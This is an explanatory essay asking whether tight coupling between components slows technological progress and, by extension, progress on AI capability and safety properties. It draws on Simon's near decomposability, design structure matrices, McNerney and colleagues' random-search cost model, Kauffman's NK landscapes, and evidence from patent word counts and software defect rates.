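# Does tight coupling between components slow progress on AI capability and alignment?

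## Components, coupling and the question about AI

In engineering, two parts of a system are coupled when changing one alters how the other performs or requires changing the other too. Coupling is a matter of degree, and a long line of work on technology holds that it slows improvement. If every change to one part affects many others, a change that helps in one place will often do harm elsewhere, and the designers have to discard it or repair the damage.

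AI is an unusual test case for the idea that tight coupling slows progress. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a single network. Training sets its billions of internal numbers, and engineers don't design it as a set of separately replaceable parts. Companies build larger systems around these models from ordinary software, whose parts engineers replace one at a time. If the idea is right, the network should be harder to improve than the software around it, and that could apply to how safely the network behaves as well as to what it can do.

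### Parts, interfaces and modules

A component is a part of a system that someone can change as a unit. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, a mathematical model of how costs fall, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) count both the parts of a product and the steps of an industrial process as components. One of their examples is the step of moving a box across a room, which a factory may first do with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. If the new belt takes only narrow boxes, the packing step has to change as well, so packing and moving are coupled. If the belt takes whatever the packers send, the factory can replace the forklift without changing the packing step.

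An interface is the agreement about what passes between two components, in this case the sizes and weights of boxes that the packers may send and the carrier must accept. While both sides keep to it, either can change internally. In *Design Rules*, Baldwin and Clark attribute the computer industry's growth to agreements of this sort. Firms built complex products from smaller subsystems that people could design independently, and designers could experiment as they liked so long as they obeyed the rules. A modular system consists of modules, which are groups of components that interact strongly with one another and weakly, through defined interfaces, with everything outside the group.

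The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave the idea its classic form in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He describes a building with perfectly insulating outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, every cubicle has a different temperature. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. Several days later, the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building. If we list the cubicles room by room in a square table and enter the rate of heat flow between each pair, the large numbers fall into blocks along the diagonal, and all the numbers outside the blocks are zero or smaller than some small bound, ε.

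Simon calls a system with such a table nearly decomposable. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each depends on the others only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to track temperature across the whole building. The smaller ε has to be, the fewer real systems qualify.

Simon also tied this structure to speed. In his example, two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches of about 1,000 parts. When Tempus stops to answer the telephone, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora first makes stable sub-assemblies of about ten parts, so an interruption undoes only a small part of his work. Simon estimates that if there is a one per cent chance of interruption each time a part is added, Tempus takes about four thousand times as long as Hora to make a watch.

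A second illustration is closer to a designer's work. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and someone who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, about five hundred attempts are enough, because each dial can be left in place once it clicks. The click matters as much as the separateness of the dials. Without it, the dials still turn independently, but nobody can tell whether one is set correctly unless the other nine are too. Forty years later, Simon (2002) applied the same reasoning to living things in *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*. He argued that under mutation and natural selection, nearly decomposable organisms gain fitness much faster than others.

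### Reading a design structure matrix

Engineers record coupling in a design structure matrix (DSM), a square table with one row and one column for each component. *Design and Structure Matrix (DSM)*, a page kept by researchers in the field, credits Don Steward with the first published version. *The design structure system* (Steward, 1981) addresses a planning problem. The quantities a designer must set often depend on one another in a circle, so a planner has to choose which to estimate first and how to iterate.

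McNerney and colleagues mark row *i*, column *j* of a matrix when changing component *j* affects component *i*. In one four-component example, changing component 1 affects only that component, changing 2 affects 1 and 2, changing 3 affects 2, 3 and 4, and changing 4 affects all four.

| | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Affects 1** | X | X | | X |
| **Affects 2** | | X | X | X |
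| **Affects 3** | | | X | X |
| **Affects 4** | | | X | X |

Each column shows every component that a change to one component can affect. The number of marks in the column is that component's connectivity, *d*, which includes the component itself. Components 1 to 4 here have connectivities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. An engineer who changes component 1 has to check only that component, while an engineer who changes component 4 has to check the whole system. Each row shows which components can affect a given component when they change. Component 1 has a connectivity of 1, but changes to components 2 and 4 can still affect it.

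Components 3 and 4 affect each other. *Introduction to DSM* reserves the word "coupled" for mutual pairs like this and calls a one-way link, such as the one from 2 to 1, sequential. In the broader usage of McNerney and colleagues' model, both kinds of link count as coupling. Components 1 and 3 have no direct link, but a change to 3 may force a change to 2, which then affects 1. An empty cell therefore does not guarantee that a change to one component will leave the other unaffected.

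If an engineer can reorder the components so that most marks fall into blocks along the diagonal, those blocks are candidate modules, the matrix's counterpart to Simon's rooms. Components 3 and 4 nearly form one, but the marks above them in rows 1 and 2 prevent it. Tyson Browning, in Scientific American's *The Design Structure Matrix*, describes a finer version that replaces each mark with a number, such as the probability that a change in one element will cause a change in another. Many authors swap the rows and columns, so readers of other matrices should check the labels first.

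### Perrow's tight coupling, and mere size

The sociologist Charles Perrow did much to make the phrase "tight coupling" famous, but he meant something else by it. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999; first published in 1984) calls a process tightly coupled when it must finish within a certain time once it has started. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) traces the idea to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Small local failures are inevitable in a complex plant, and tight internal connections occasionally let them spread until the whole system fails.

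Perrow uses coupling to describe how fast a failure spreads through a system in operation. In design, the term refers to whether changing one part of a system requires changing others. A production line with no stock between its stations is tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, because one stoppage halts the whole line, but its owner may still be able to replace one machine with a better one without changing the rest.

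The two senses often go together. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) attributes the safety of air traffic control to deliberate decoupling. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors, limited the handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. Perrow, too, argues that modules both keep a failure from spreading and let engineers test and reinvent one part without testing the whole.

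A system's size is separate from how tightly its components are coupled. A safe with a thousand clicking dials takes about 50,000 attempts to open, while one with three silent dials takes about 500,000. Likewise, in McNerney and colleagues' model, the long-run rate of improvement depends on how many components each change disturbs, not on the total number.

### How AI systems are put together

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. People don't choose the individual weights of a language model; a program sets them through training. The program shows the model a stretch of text and compares its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the token that actually follows. It then works out which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats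 this over a dataset that, for current models, contains tens of trillions of tokens, according to *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026).

A model that has only been through this process can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training, the training that follows, shapes how it behaves. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of language models, describes a typical sequence. The developers first pretrain the model, put it through "midtraining" and extend it to long documents. They then train it on example answers (supervised finetuning), on comparisons between better and worse answers (preference tuning), and by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, gains in the year before its publication came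 increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, and less from larger models alone.

Two designs that recur in arguments about coupling are monolithic networks and mixtures of experts. A monolithic network is one neural network whose parameters train together, with no parts that its designers meant to change separately. A mixture of experts is a network in which some stages hold several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to some of them. Salatiello writes any modular model of this sort as *f*(*x*) = *g*(*r*(*x*)), where *x* is the input, *r* selects the active modules and *g* combines their outputs, often as a weighted sum. Developers commonly train the router and the experts together, so they may not be able to change one expert alone even though it is a separate block.

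The third design leaves the network unchanged and builds a scaffold around it. A scaffold is the ordinary code, tools, prompts and checks that turn one or more models into a working system. In a coding agent, for example, a model proposes an edit, one program runs the tests and returns any errors, and another blocks forbidden commands. An engineer can rewrite the program that runs the tests without changing the model's weights. They can also swap in a newer model, though prompts that worked well with the old one may then need changes.

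### What counts as a component

Simon calls the choice of where to stop dividing a system into parts "somewhat arbitrary". An astronomer can treat a star as elementary, and a biologist can treat a cell that way. McNerney and colleagues point out that this choice affects measured complexity, which will generally differ between a matrix of whole systems, such as a vehicle's electrical system and fuel system, and a matrix of individual parts. In AI there are at least four plausible levels of division.

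The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) treats single parameters, or weights, as the smallest components of a model. A matrix with a row for each weight would have billions of rows, and many of its columns would be largely filled, because a weight near the input changes the numbers that reach everything after it.

The components can also be learned behaviours, such as translating French or refusing to help build a weapon. A change is then further training aimed at one behaviour, and a mark in the matrix means that this training altered another. Researchers call this effect transfer, and it can help or harm the second behaviour.

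Training stages are another kind of component. In *ArchSpace* (2026), a study of language-model architectures, each long-context run starts from a pretrained model's saved weights and the saved internal state of the training algorithm, then trains on about ten billion more tokens. A team can change the long-context stage without redoing pretraining, but if it changes pretraining, it has to run the long-context stage again. The dependence is one-way, like the link from component 2 to component 1 in the matrix above.

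At the coarsest level, the components are programs, and the whole neural network takes up one row and one column of the dependency matrix, alongside the scaffold's tools and checks. The same product can therefore look densely coupled to someone adjusting the weights and quite modular to someone maintaining the code around them.

Even inside a single network, whether the parts look separate depends on how the network is divided. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) distinguishes three nested tests. The strictest asks whether separate functions use separate neurons. A looser test first allows the researcher to rotate the space of the network's internal activity, so that each part is a set of directions rather than neurons. The loosest allows a wider class of linear transformations. A network can fail the strictest test and pass the loosest. Training can also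 produce parts that nobody designed. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports modular organization that emerged in language models and compares it with human cognition.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "modularity", which, as *Modularity in Deep Learning* notes, covers several properties, including specialization, autonomy and replaceability. A region of a network may specialize in one function and still be impossible to replace without disrupting the rest. The claim that tight coupling slows progress depends on autonomy and replaceability rather than specialization.

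### The argument in five premises

The case that coupling holds AI back runs as follows.

1. Designs whose components are strongly coupled improve more slowly than designs whose components are weakly coupled.
2. Monolithic networks are coupled in the sense that premise 1 requires.
3. People improve AI by the kind of search that coupling slows, in which they change a part, test the result and keep the change if it helps.
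4. What holds for capability also holds for safety properties, meaning stated requirements on behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests or reporting failures truthfully.
5. Modular or scaffolded systems are less coupled, and their cost is acceptable.

The first three premises together imply that a monolithic network's capability improves more slowly than a less coupled design's would with the same effort. Because this conclusion is comparative, the speed of AI progress cannot by itself prove or refute it.

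Premise 4 covers three jobs that coupling might affect differently. Improvement means strengthening a safety property, for example by making a model refuse more dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones. Localization means finding the part of a system responsible for a property, or designing the system to have such a part. Verification means establishing, by proof or by bounded testing, that the system has the property. Evidence about one job does not necessarily apply to the others, because a developer can improve a behaviour without knowing which part of the network produces it, and can test a system without examining its internals.

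Premise 5 offers advice based on the diagnosis. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) is a recent example of this advice. It lists brittleness, opacity and inflexibility as limitations of monolithic systems and proposes specialized modules modelled on the brain's cortex. It cites a 2015 experiment in which modular networks were better than monolithic ones at learning new tasks while keeping what they had already learned. According to *Modularity and Innovation* (2004), however, the literature on product design favours modular structures when flexibility and rapid innovation matter more than overall performance. This leaves open what a developer who wants the best performance available should do.

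## Why interacting components slow trial-and-error improvement

Products usually get cheaper to make as manufacturers make more of them. In 1936 T. P. Wright showed that the cost of building a given aircraft fell along a smooth curve as cumulative output grew. Researchers have since drawn such "experience curves" for many technologies, from ethanol to transistors. On a typical curve, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost per item by 20%. Forecasters still widely use these curves to predict energy costs, though *The structure of technological learning* (2026) objects that the standard version attributes the whole fall in cost to cumulative deployment and overlooks the mechanisms behind it.

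In 2011, McNerney and colleagues published a model in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that explains how coupling can slow improvement. In the model, people try random changes to a design and keep the ones that help. Coupling determines how steep the resulting improvement curve is. The model therefore gives a precise form to the argument's first premise, that strongly coupled designs improve more slowly.

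### The rules of the search

A design in the model has *n* components, and its cost is the sum of their costs. In the simplest version, every component has the same connectivity *d*, which again includes the component itself. Each attempt at innovation has four steps.

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Look up in the design structure matrix every component that it affects. These form its cluster.
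3. Draw a new cost at random for every component in the cluster.
4. Keep all the new costs if their sum is lower than the cluster's old total. Otherwise discard them all.

The factory with the forklift might spend 10 cents moving each box and 10 cents packing it. The conveyor belt for narrow boxes cuts the moving cost to 4 cents but raises the packing cost to 13. The total falls from 20 cents to 17, so the factory keeps the belt. If the packing cost had risen to 17 cents, the total would have been 21, and the factory would have gone back to the forklift and lost the saving on moving.

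The model has another parameter, γ (gamma), which measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. For low costs, the chance that a randomly drawn version costs less than *c* is proportional to *c*^γ. Suppose this holds over the whole range from zero to the maximum cost. When γ is 1, all costs are equally likely, so 10% of draws land in the cheapest tenth of the range. When γ is 2, only 1% do. A high γ therefore means that cheap versions of a component are rare, whether or not the component is linked to others.

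### One component

Take a single component with γ = 1, and measure its cost *c* as a fraction of the maximum. A random draw beats the current cost with probability *c*. A draw that succeeds falls, on average, halfway between zero and *c*, so it saves *c*/2. Multiplying the saving by the chance of getting it gives the average change in cost per attempt:

d*c*/d*t* ≈ −(*c*/2) × *c* = −½*c*²

Here *t* counts attempts. An attempt saves on average 0.125 of the maximum cost when the current cost is half the maximum, and 0.005 when it is a tenth. Progress is 25 times slower at the lower cost, which is a fifth of the higher one, because successful attempts are rarer and each saves less.

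Solving the equation gives a cost that falls in proportion to 1/*t*. The shortcut gives the right shape for the curve but the wrong constant. McNerney and colleagues show that the exact average cost is 1/(1 + *t*), which is a tenth of the maximum after nine attempts and a hundredth after 99. Each halving takes about as many attempts as all the previous attempts combined.

### Several components

When components are coupled, a change has to lower the total cost of a whole cluster. Suppose every component is at a tenth of its maximum cost, again with γ = 1. If *d* = 1, an attempt succeeds 10% of the time.

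If *d* = 2, each attempt draws two random numbers between 0 and 1, which we can plot as a point in a square. The attempt succeeds when the numbers add up to less than 0.2. The points that meet this condition form a triangle in one corner of the square with an area of 0.02, so the chance of success is 2%. In half of the successful cases both components get cheaper, and in the other half one gets more expensive but the other's cost falls by more.

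With three components the square becomes a cube and the triangle a small pyramid in its corner. The general formula for the chance of success is

*p* = (*nC*)^*d* / *d*!

where *C* is the cluster's current total cost and *d*! stands for 1 × 2 × ... × *d*. The model sets each component's maximum cost at 1/*n*, so *nC* is simply the cluster's cost measured in units of one component's maximum. For *d* = 4 in the example, *nC* is 0.4 and the chance is about 0.1%. For *d* = 10 it is about one in 3.6 million.

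The formula applies once the cluster's cost is fairly low (*nC* no greater than 1). Earlier in the model's search, coupling does much less harm and can even speed up improvement, because one attempt can improve several components. When every component is at half its maximum cost, a redraw succeeds half the time whatever the value of *d*, since the new total is equally likely to be above or below the old one. An average attempt then saves 0.125 of one component's maximum cost when *d* = 1 and 0.167 when *d* = 2. When every component is at a tenth of its maximum cost, the average saving is 0.005 when *d* = 1 and 0.0013 when *d* = 2, so coupling slows improvement.

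The long-run result follows from the same two quantities as in the one-component case. As the total cost *c* falls, the chance of success shrinks in proportion to *c*^(γ*d*), and the average saving from a success shrinks in proportion to *c*. Together they give

d*c*/d*t* ≈ −*K* *c*^(γ*d* + 1)

where *K* is a constant for a given design. The solution is

*c*(*t*) = *c*(0) × (*t*/*t*₀ + 1)^(−1/(γ*d*))

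where *t*₀ sets the length of a slow start. Once *t* is much larger than *t*₀, cost is proportional to *t*^(−1/(γ*d*)). This is a power law, the same form as an experience curve.

To halve the cost, the total number of attempts has to grow by a factor of 2^(γ*d*). With γ = 1, that is 2^*d*.

| Connectivity *d* | Chance of success at half the maximum cost | Chance of success at a tenth of the maximum cost | Factor by which total attempts must grow to halve the cost | Cost remaining after each doubling of attempts |
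|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 4 | 71% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.45% | 8 | 79% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.11% | 16 | 84% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.00003% | 1,024 | 93% |

Suppose a team has made 1,000 attempts to lower its cost and is well past the slow start. It will halve its present cost by attempt 2,000 if *d* = 1, by attempt 8,000 if *d* = 3, and after more than a million attempts if *d* = 10. The typical 80% experience curve corresponds to γ*d* = 3.

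The total number of components affects how long the slow start lasts but not the exponent. Each attempt changes only one cluster, so tripling the number of components triples the average time between changes to any given one, and *t*₀ triples. After that, both designs improve along equally steep curves. McNerney and colleagues checked this by simulating designs of 10 and 30 components with connectivities of 1 and 4. The slopes matched the theory, although the formula predicted somewhat higher costs than the simulations produced.

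### Attempts and years

Because *t* counts attempts, we need to know how fast people make them to calculate improvement per year. If the total number of attempts doubles every year, cost eventually falls by 50% a year when *d* = 1, by 21% when *d* = 3 and by 7% when *d* = 10. A heavily coupled technology can therefore improve quickly if the number of attempts grows quickly, but a less coupled one would improve faster with the same attempts.

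In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Basnet and Magee (2016) build a model of this kind to explain why measured rates of improvement range from 3% to 65% a year across technologies. In the model, inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, so the stock of ideas grows exponentially. Each idea counts as one attempt to improve a technology, and the number of ideas a technology absorbs grows at the stock's growth rate divided by *d*.

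Coupling is half of their explanation, and the other half is how performance changes with size. A blast furnace's capacity per dollar rises roughly in line with its linear dimensions, so a 10% increase in size raises it by about 10%. Computation per unit of volume on a chip depends on the cube of the size of its features, so shrinking them by 10% raises it by more than 33%. Two equally coupled technologies can therefore improve at very different speeds, and anyone comparing only raw rates can mistake a favourable scaling law for loose coupling.

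### Which links set the pace

Real designs have some components that affect many others and some that affect few. A component in such a design can get cheaper in two ways: someone may pick it directly, or someone may pick another component whose cluster includes it. The smaller the cluster, the better the odds, so in the long run most of a component's improvement comes through the smallest cluster it belongs to. The component whose smallest cluster is largest improves most slowly and eventually accounts for most of the cost. The size of that cluster is the design complexity, *d**:

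*d** = max over *i* of (the smallest *d* among the components that affect *i*)

For the four-component matrix in the previous section, the calculation runs as follows.

| Component | Components that affect it | Their connectivities | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 3 |

The largest number in the last column is 3, so *d** = 3. Component 4 has a connectivity of 4, but it doesn't limit the overall rate of improvement, because engineers can also improve it by changing component 3.

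If the engineers add an interface so that changing component 3 no longer affects component 2, component 3's connectivity drops to 2. The smallest values become 1, 2, 2 and 2, and *d** falls to 2. With γ = 1, halving the cost then takes four times as many attempts instead of eight times as many.

Suppose instead that they cut the link from component 4 to component 1. Component 4's connectivity drops from 4 to 3, but the smallest values are still 1, 2, 3 and 3, so *d** stays at 3. The engineers gain a second, equally hard way to improve components 3 and 4, which may bring some savings sooner. But the long-run exponent does not change, so simplifying the most connected component is the wrong choice here.

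The average number of links per component is therefore a poor guide to how fast a design will improve. A component that affects many others slows improvement only a little if each component it affects also belongs to a smaller cluster. A bottleneck arises when a component belongs only to large clusters.

### Steady progress and jumps

The number of bottlenecks determines how smooth progress is. McNerney and colleagues compared three designs of seven components each, running the search 50,000 times on each design. In the first, *d** was 2 and four components had that value. These four came to make up most of the total cost, but the total fell fairly steadily because they improved at similar rates and at different moments.

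In the second design, the smallest cluster for component 7 had four components, while the next slowest component had a smallest cluster of two. Component 7 soon made up nearly all the cost, so the total stayed flat until a change to component 7 succeeded, and then it dropped sharply. With γ = 1, a successful redraw of a cluster with one expensive component and three cheap ones reduces the expensive component's cost to about a fifth of its former level, on average. The three cheap components get more expensive for a while, but changes to smaller clusters soon bring their costs back down. The results for a third design, with two dominant components, fell between those of the first two.

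When a single bottleneck dominates, progress depends heavily on luck. Two factories with the same design and search rules can have very different costs after the same number of attempts because one happened to find an improvement to the bottleneck and the other has not yet done so. A long period without progress is normal in such a design and does not show that improvement has ended.

### Muth, production recipes and Kauffman's landscapes

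Muth (1986) had already studied the one-component case in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, explaining the experience curve as the result of random search within a fixed population of technological possibilities. His account also fits slow starts, irregular improvement and an eventual end to cost reduction. But in the model by McNerney and colleagues, each component has unlimited possible versions, with costs arbitrarily close to zero, so progress slows but never stops.

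Auerswald, Kauffman, Lobo and Shell extended Muth's idea in 2000 with the production recipe model. A recipe consists of several processes, and changing one can alter the cost of others. According to Basnet and Magee, this was the first in this line of models to include interactions. Auerswald and colleagues simulated the model and found curves that looked like power laws in some circumstances. McNerney and colleagues removed several of the original model's six parameters so that they could derive the exponent by calculation.

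The NK model from biology also scores combinations at random. The biologist Stuart Kauffman devised it to study evolution when one gene's effect depends on other genes. Kauffman and Johnsen (1991), in *Coevolution to the Edge of Chaos*, describe an organism with *N* genes, each in state 0 or 1. Each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of *K* other genes. For each gene, the model assigns a random contribution between 0 and 1 to every combination of those *K* + 1 states, and the organism's fitness is the average of its genes' contributions. Evolution changes one gene at a time and keeps the change if fitness rises. It stops at a local peak, where no single change raises fitness.

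Their example has three genes, each of which depends on the other two. The eight possible organisms have these fitnesses:

| Genes | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The best organism is 100. But a search that starts at 001 can improve only by moving to 011, and from there only by moving to 111, where it stops with a fitness of 0.70. To reach 100, it would have to change the second and third genes together, because either change alone lowers its fitness.

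At *K* = 0 the genes are independent, and every search climbs to the same peak in about *N*/2 steps. When every gene depends on every other, there are roughly 2^*N*/(*N* + 1) peaks. With ten genes, that is about 93 peaks, and a search typically stops after two or three steps. Even with 10,000 genes, it stops after about nine. As the number of genes grows, the fitness of a typical peak in these fully coupled landscapes falls towards 0.5, the average for an organism picked at random. Kauffman calls this the complexity catastrophe.

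In *NK Fitness Landscapes*, Altenberg (1997) attributes the effect to conflicting constraints. A change that improves one gene's contribution to fitness also changes the contributions of other genes, and a gene's best state may no longer be best once the genes that affect it change. He records these dependencies in a table of genes against fitness contributions, much like a design structure matrix. In the NK model, *K* is the number of other genes that affect a given gene, counted along a row of such a matrix, whereas *d* is the number of components that a given component affects, including itself, counted down a column. If every gene depends on *K* others, the average *d* is *K* + 1.

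In the NK model, a highly coupled search gets stuck and never reaches a good design. In McNerney and colleagues' model, coupling only slows the search, because a better draw always exists. Firms in market economies keep improving their products, which fits slow progress better than a permanent halt, although economists have used rugged landscapes to describe firms stuck with second-rate products.

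Whether a search gets stuck in the NK model also depends on the size of its moves. *Getting higher on rugged landscapes* (2022) compares single-gene changes with inversions, which alter several sites at once. As *K* rose past a low value, searches using single-gene changes reached fitness levels that fell towards 0.5. Searches using inversions reached higher peaks at almost every *K*, and their fitness did not fall to that level.

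Altenberg also describes an experiment in which the pattern of coupling itself could change. A program built an artificial genome one gene at a time, giving each new gene random connections and keeping it only if fitness rose. As fitness increased, selection increasingly favoured genes that affected few functions. Likewise, in McNerney and colleagues' model, a wide cluster slows improvement only a little when a design is poor but a great deal when it is good.

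### What the assumptions do

The model has *d* in the exponent because it assumes that components are redrawn blindly and independently. Each new version is drawn without reference to the old one, so an engineer who has cut a packing line's cost to a tenth of the original puts the whole gain at risk whenever she replaces the conveyor belt. Success then requires several good draws at once. Many real changes, however, are adjustments to something that already works. If an adjustment is small enough, its side effects are small too, and a random one has a roughly even chance of helping, however many components it affects. McNerney and colleagues suggest a variant in which each attempt starts from the current design, and they concede that this could change the predictions. Neural network training is even further from blind search, because it calculates a direction of improvement before each step.

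The model may understate how much interacting components slow improvement. It counts redrawing ten components as one attempt, the same as redrawing one, but testing ten interacting components usually takes more work.

When costs add up across components, a gain in one can offset a loss in another. McNerney and colleagues note that their results apply to any performance measure that adds up this way. Some measures don't, such as the strength of a chain, where extra strength in one link can't make up for a loss in another. If designers insist that no component may get worse, coupling slows improvement more than the model implies. When every component's cost is a tenth of its maximum, the chance that new draws for a cluster of four will lower all four costs is one in 10,000, compared with about one in 1,000 for lowering their total.

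The model treats the matrix of dependencies between components as fixed, so it leaves out redesign. Engineers often improve a technology by changing which parts depend on which, and under the model's assumptions any such change that lowers *d** would make all later progress faster. The economist Koen Frenken, who was not involved in the work, told MIT News in 2011 that research budgets should also go towards simplifying existing technologies so that people learn faster how to improve them.

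Physics limits how far engineers can simplify a design, according to work by Daniel Whitney that Basnet and Magee describe. Machines that carry power are harder to divide into modules than chips that carry information. To transfer the most power, for instance, an engineer has to match the electrical properties of the sending and receiving parts, which couples them. Limits on weight and size force single parts to do several jobs, and waste heat links parts that were not designed to interact.

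The search also keeps no record of past attempts, so it can repeat a failure and cannot favor the kinds of change that tend to work. McNerney and colleagues write that an "intelligent designer should be able to do better" by drawing on science and on past designs. According to *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019), search models explain power-law improvement over repeated attempts, but not why those attempts divide into two groups that follow diverging paths.

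Knowing how the parts interact can help a great deal when the interactions follow an orderly pattern. Altenberg reports that on NK landscapes where each gene depends on its nearest neighbours along the chromosome, an algorithm can find the best organism in a number of steps proportional to 2^*K* × *N*. When each gene depends on two or more genes scattered at random, the problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves it quickly in every case. Simple uphill searches, which don't use knowledge of the interactions, behave much the same on both kinds of landscape.

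In McNerney and colleagues' formula, γ reflects both how hard the problem is and how good inventors are at solving it. The exponent depends on γ multiplied by *d*, so halving γ offsets a doubling of *d*. A slow experience curve may therefore result from tight coupling, difficult components or unskilled search, and the researchers admit that γ is hard to measure independently. They propose comparing many technologies in the hope that differences in γ average out. Co-author Jessika Trancik told MIT News that the method was most useful for comparing technologies "whose components are similar, but whose design complexity is different". *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* takes the broader approach and uses patents to test the prediction across many technologies.

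## Evidence from patents, software and coding agents

The random-search model predicts that a technology's rate of improvement is proportional to 1/*d*, other things being equal. Testing this requires a measure of coupling that works for technologies as different as batteries and aircraft. In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (*PLoS ONE*, 2017), Subarna Basnet and Christopher Magee used the text of patents. Design structure matrices were the obvious alternative, but they found only one for a technology whose improvement rate they knew. Making one for a complex product requires interviewing many of its engineers, which may be impossible if the product was designed thirty years ago.

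### Counting six words in patents

The study covers 27 technologies whose performance improved by 3% to 65% a year. For each, Basnet and Magee collected the 100 most-cited relevant patents, or slightly fewer where they could not retrieve the text. They kept the title, abstract, background and summary, where inventors tend to describe what is wrong with existing designs, and left out the claims and detailed description.

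Two researchers read 60 patents on batteries, capacitors, wind power, solar cells and CT scanners to find words that signal interactions. They looked for passages in which improving one function harmed another, one part constrained another, or a part had unwanted side effects. In one patent, for example, a capacitor needs a tight seal to "prevent" its liquid from leaking out and damaging the electronics around it. The researchers found 30 candidate words and kept six: *prevent*, *undesirable*, *requirement*, *failure*, *disadvantage* and *overcome*. They dropped *problem* because inventors often use it for poor performance alone, such as slow scanning, and *parasitic* because it never appeared in the patents for 12 of the technologies.

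They then counted how often the six words appeared per 100,000 words of text. Aircraft, electric power transmission and flywheels had the highest counts, and CT scanners, superconductors and MRI the lowest. Technologies with lower counts tended to improve faster. The correlation between improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was +0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Unrelated quantities would produce a correlation that strong in only about two of every thousand samples (p = 0.002). The rank correlation was 0.63.

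The word count accounts for a little under a third of the variation in improvement rates (0.56² = 0.31). This estimate is rough because there are only 27 data points. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.23 to 0.78, which corresponds to roughly 5% to 60% of the variation.

As a check, Basnet and Magee recalculated the correlation in 20 random subsets of 14 technologies. It was always positive, ranging from 0.41 to 0.81 with an average of 0.59, so no single technology is responsible for the result. But the subsets overlap heavily (two of them share about seven technologies on average), so they aren't 20 independent tests, and any bias in the full sample would appear in all of them.

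### Other explanations for the correlation

Heavy regulation could also explain why an industry's patents often use words such as *fail*, *prevent* and *requirement*. Aircraft fit this explanation, but CT and MRI scanners, which are regulated medical devices, have some of the lowest counts.

Age is harder to dismiss, and the study did not control for it. Aircraft, power transmission and milling machines, which all score high, are old technologies, while the low-scoring CT, MRI and stereolithography (a 3D-printing method) date from the 1970s and 1980s. Inventors in an old field have more past designs to criticise, and the easy improvements may be gone. But the improvement rates come from fairly steady exponential trends between 1976 and 2013, so an old technology has not necessarily slowed down.

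The most serious gap in Basnet and Magee's study is that it didn't measure scaling. The model they set out to test has two causes of fast improvement, weak coupling and favourable scaling. Basnet and Magee treat the missing variable as noise, which would make the effect of coupling look weaker than it is. But leaving it out could also make the effect look stronger. Whitney considers chips easier to divide into modules than machines that carry power, and chips also benefit greatly from miniaturization. If information technologies tend to have both weak coupling and favourable scaling, some of the improvement that the correlation attributes to coupling is due to scaling.

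The word count is also a rough proxy for *d*. The researchers checked how often the words signalled interactions in only five of the 27 technologies, where the rate ranged from 72% for *failure* to 98% for *overcome*. At best, the count measures a technology's average amount of interaction. In McNerney and colleagues' model, a bottleneck sets the long-run pace of improvement, so even a perfect measure of the average would predict that pace imperfectly.

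It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the word count on these technologies or others. Magee and other colleagues later forecast improvement rates from the pattern of citations between patents, but that pattern doesn't measure interactions directly. For now, the cross-technology evidence for premise 1 is one moderate correlation in the predicted direction.

### Defects and productivity in coupled software

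Dependencies can be studied more closely in software, because a program can extract them from the source code and a company's records show who changed what. For his MIT doctoral thesis, *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity*, Sturtevant (2013) studied eight successive releases of one commercial product from a company given the pseudonym Iron Bridge.

Sturtevant classified each source file by its direct and indirect links to other files. Core files depend on many files and have many files depending on them, while peripheral files have few links in either direction. Utility files depend on few files but have many depending on them, and control files depend on many but have few depending on them. He then used 94,364 observations of files to estimate how many bug fixes a file would need per release. He controlled for each file's length, age, other recent changes and the complexity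 of its code, measured by the number of branches in its most complex function.

For a typical file of 550 lines, the estimates were as follows.

| Code inside the file | Peripheral | Utility | Control | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Complicated | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

A core file needed 3.4 times as many bug fixes as a peripheral file with equally complicated code. The difference between simple and complicated code in the same position was smaller.

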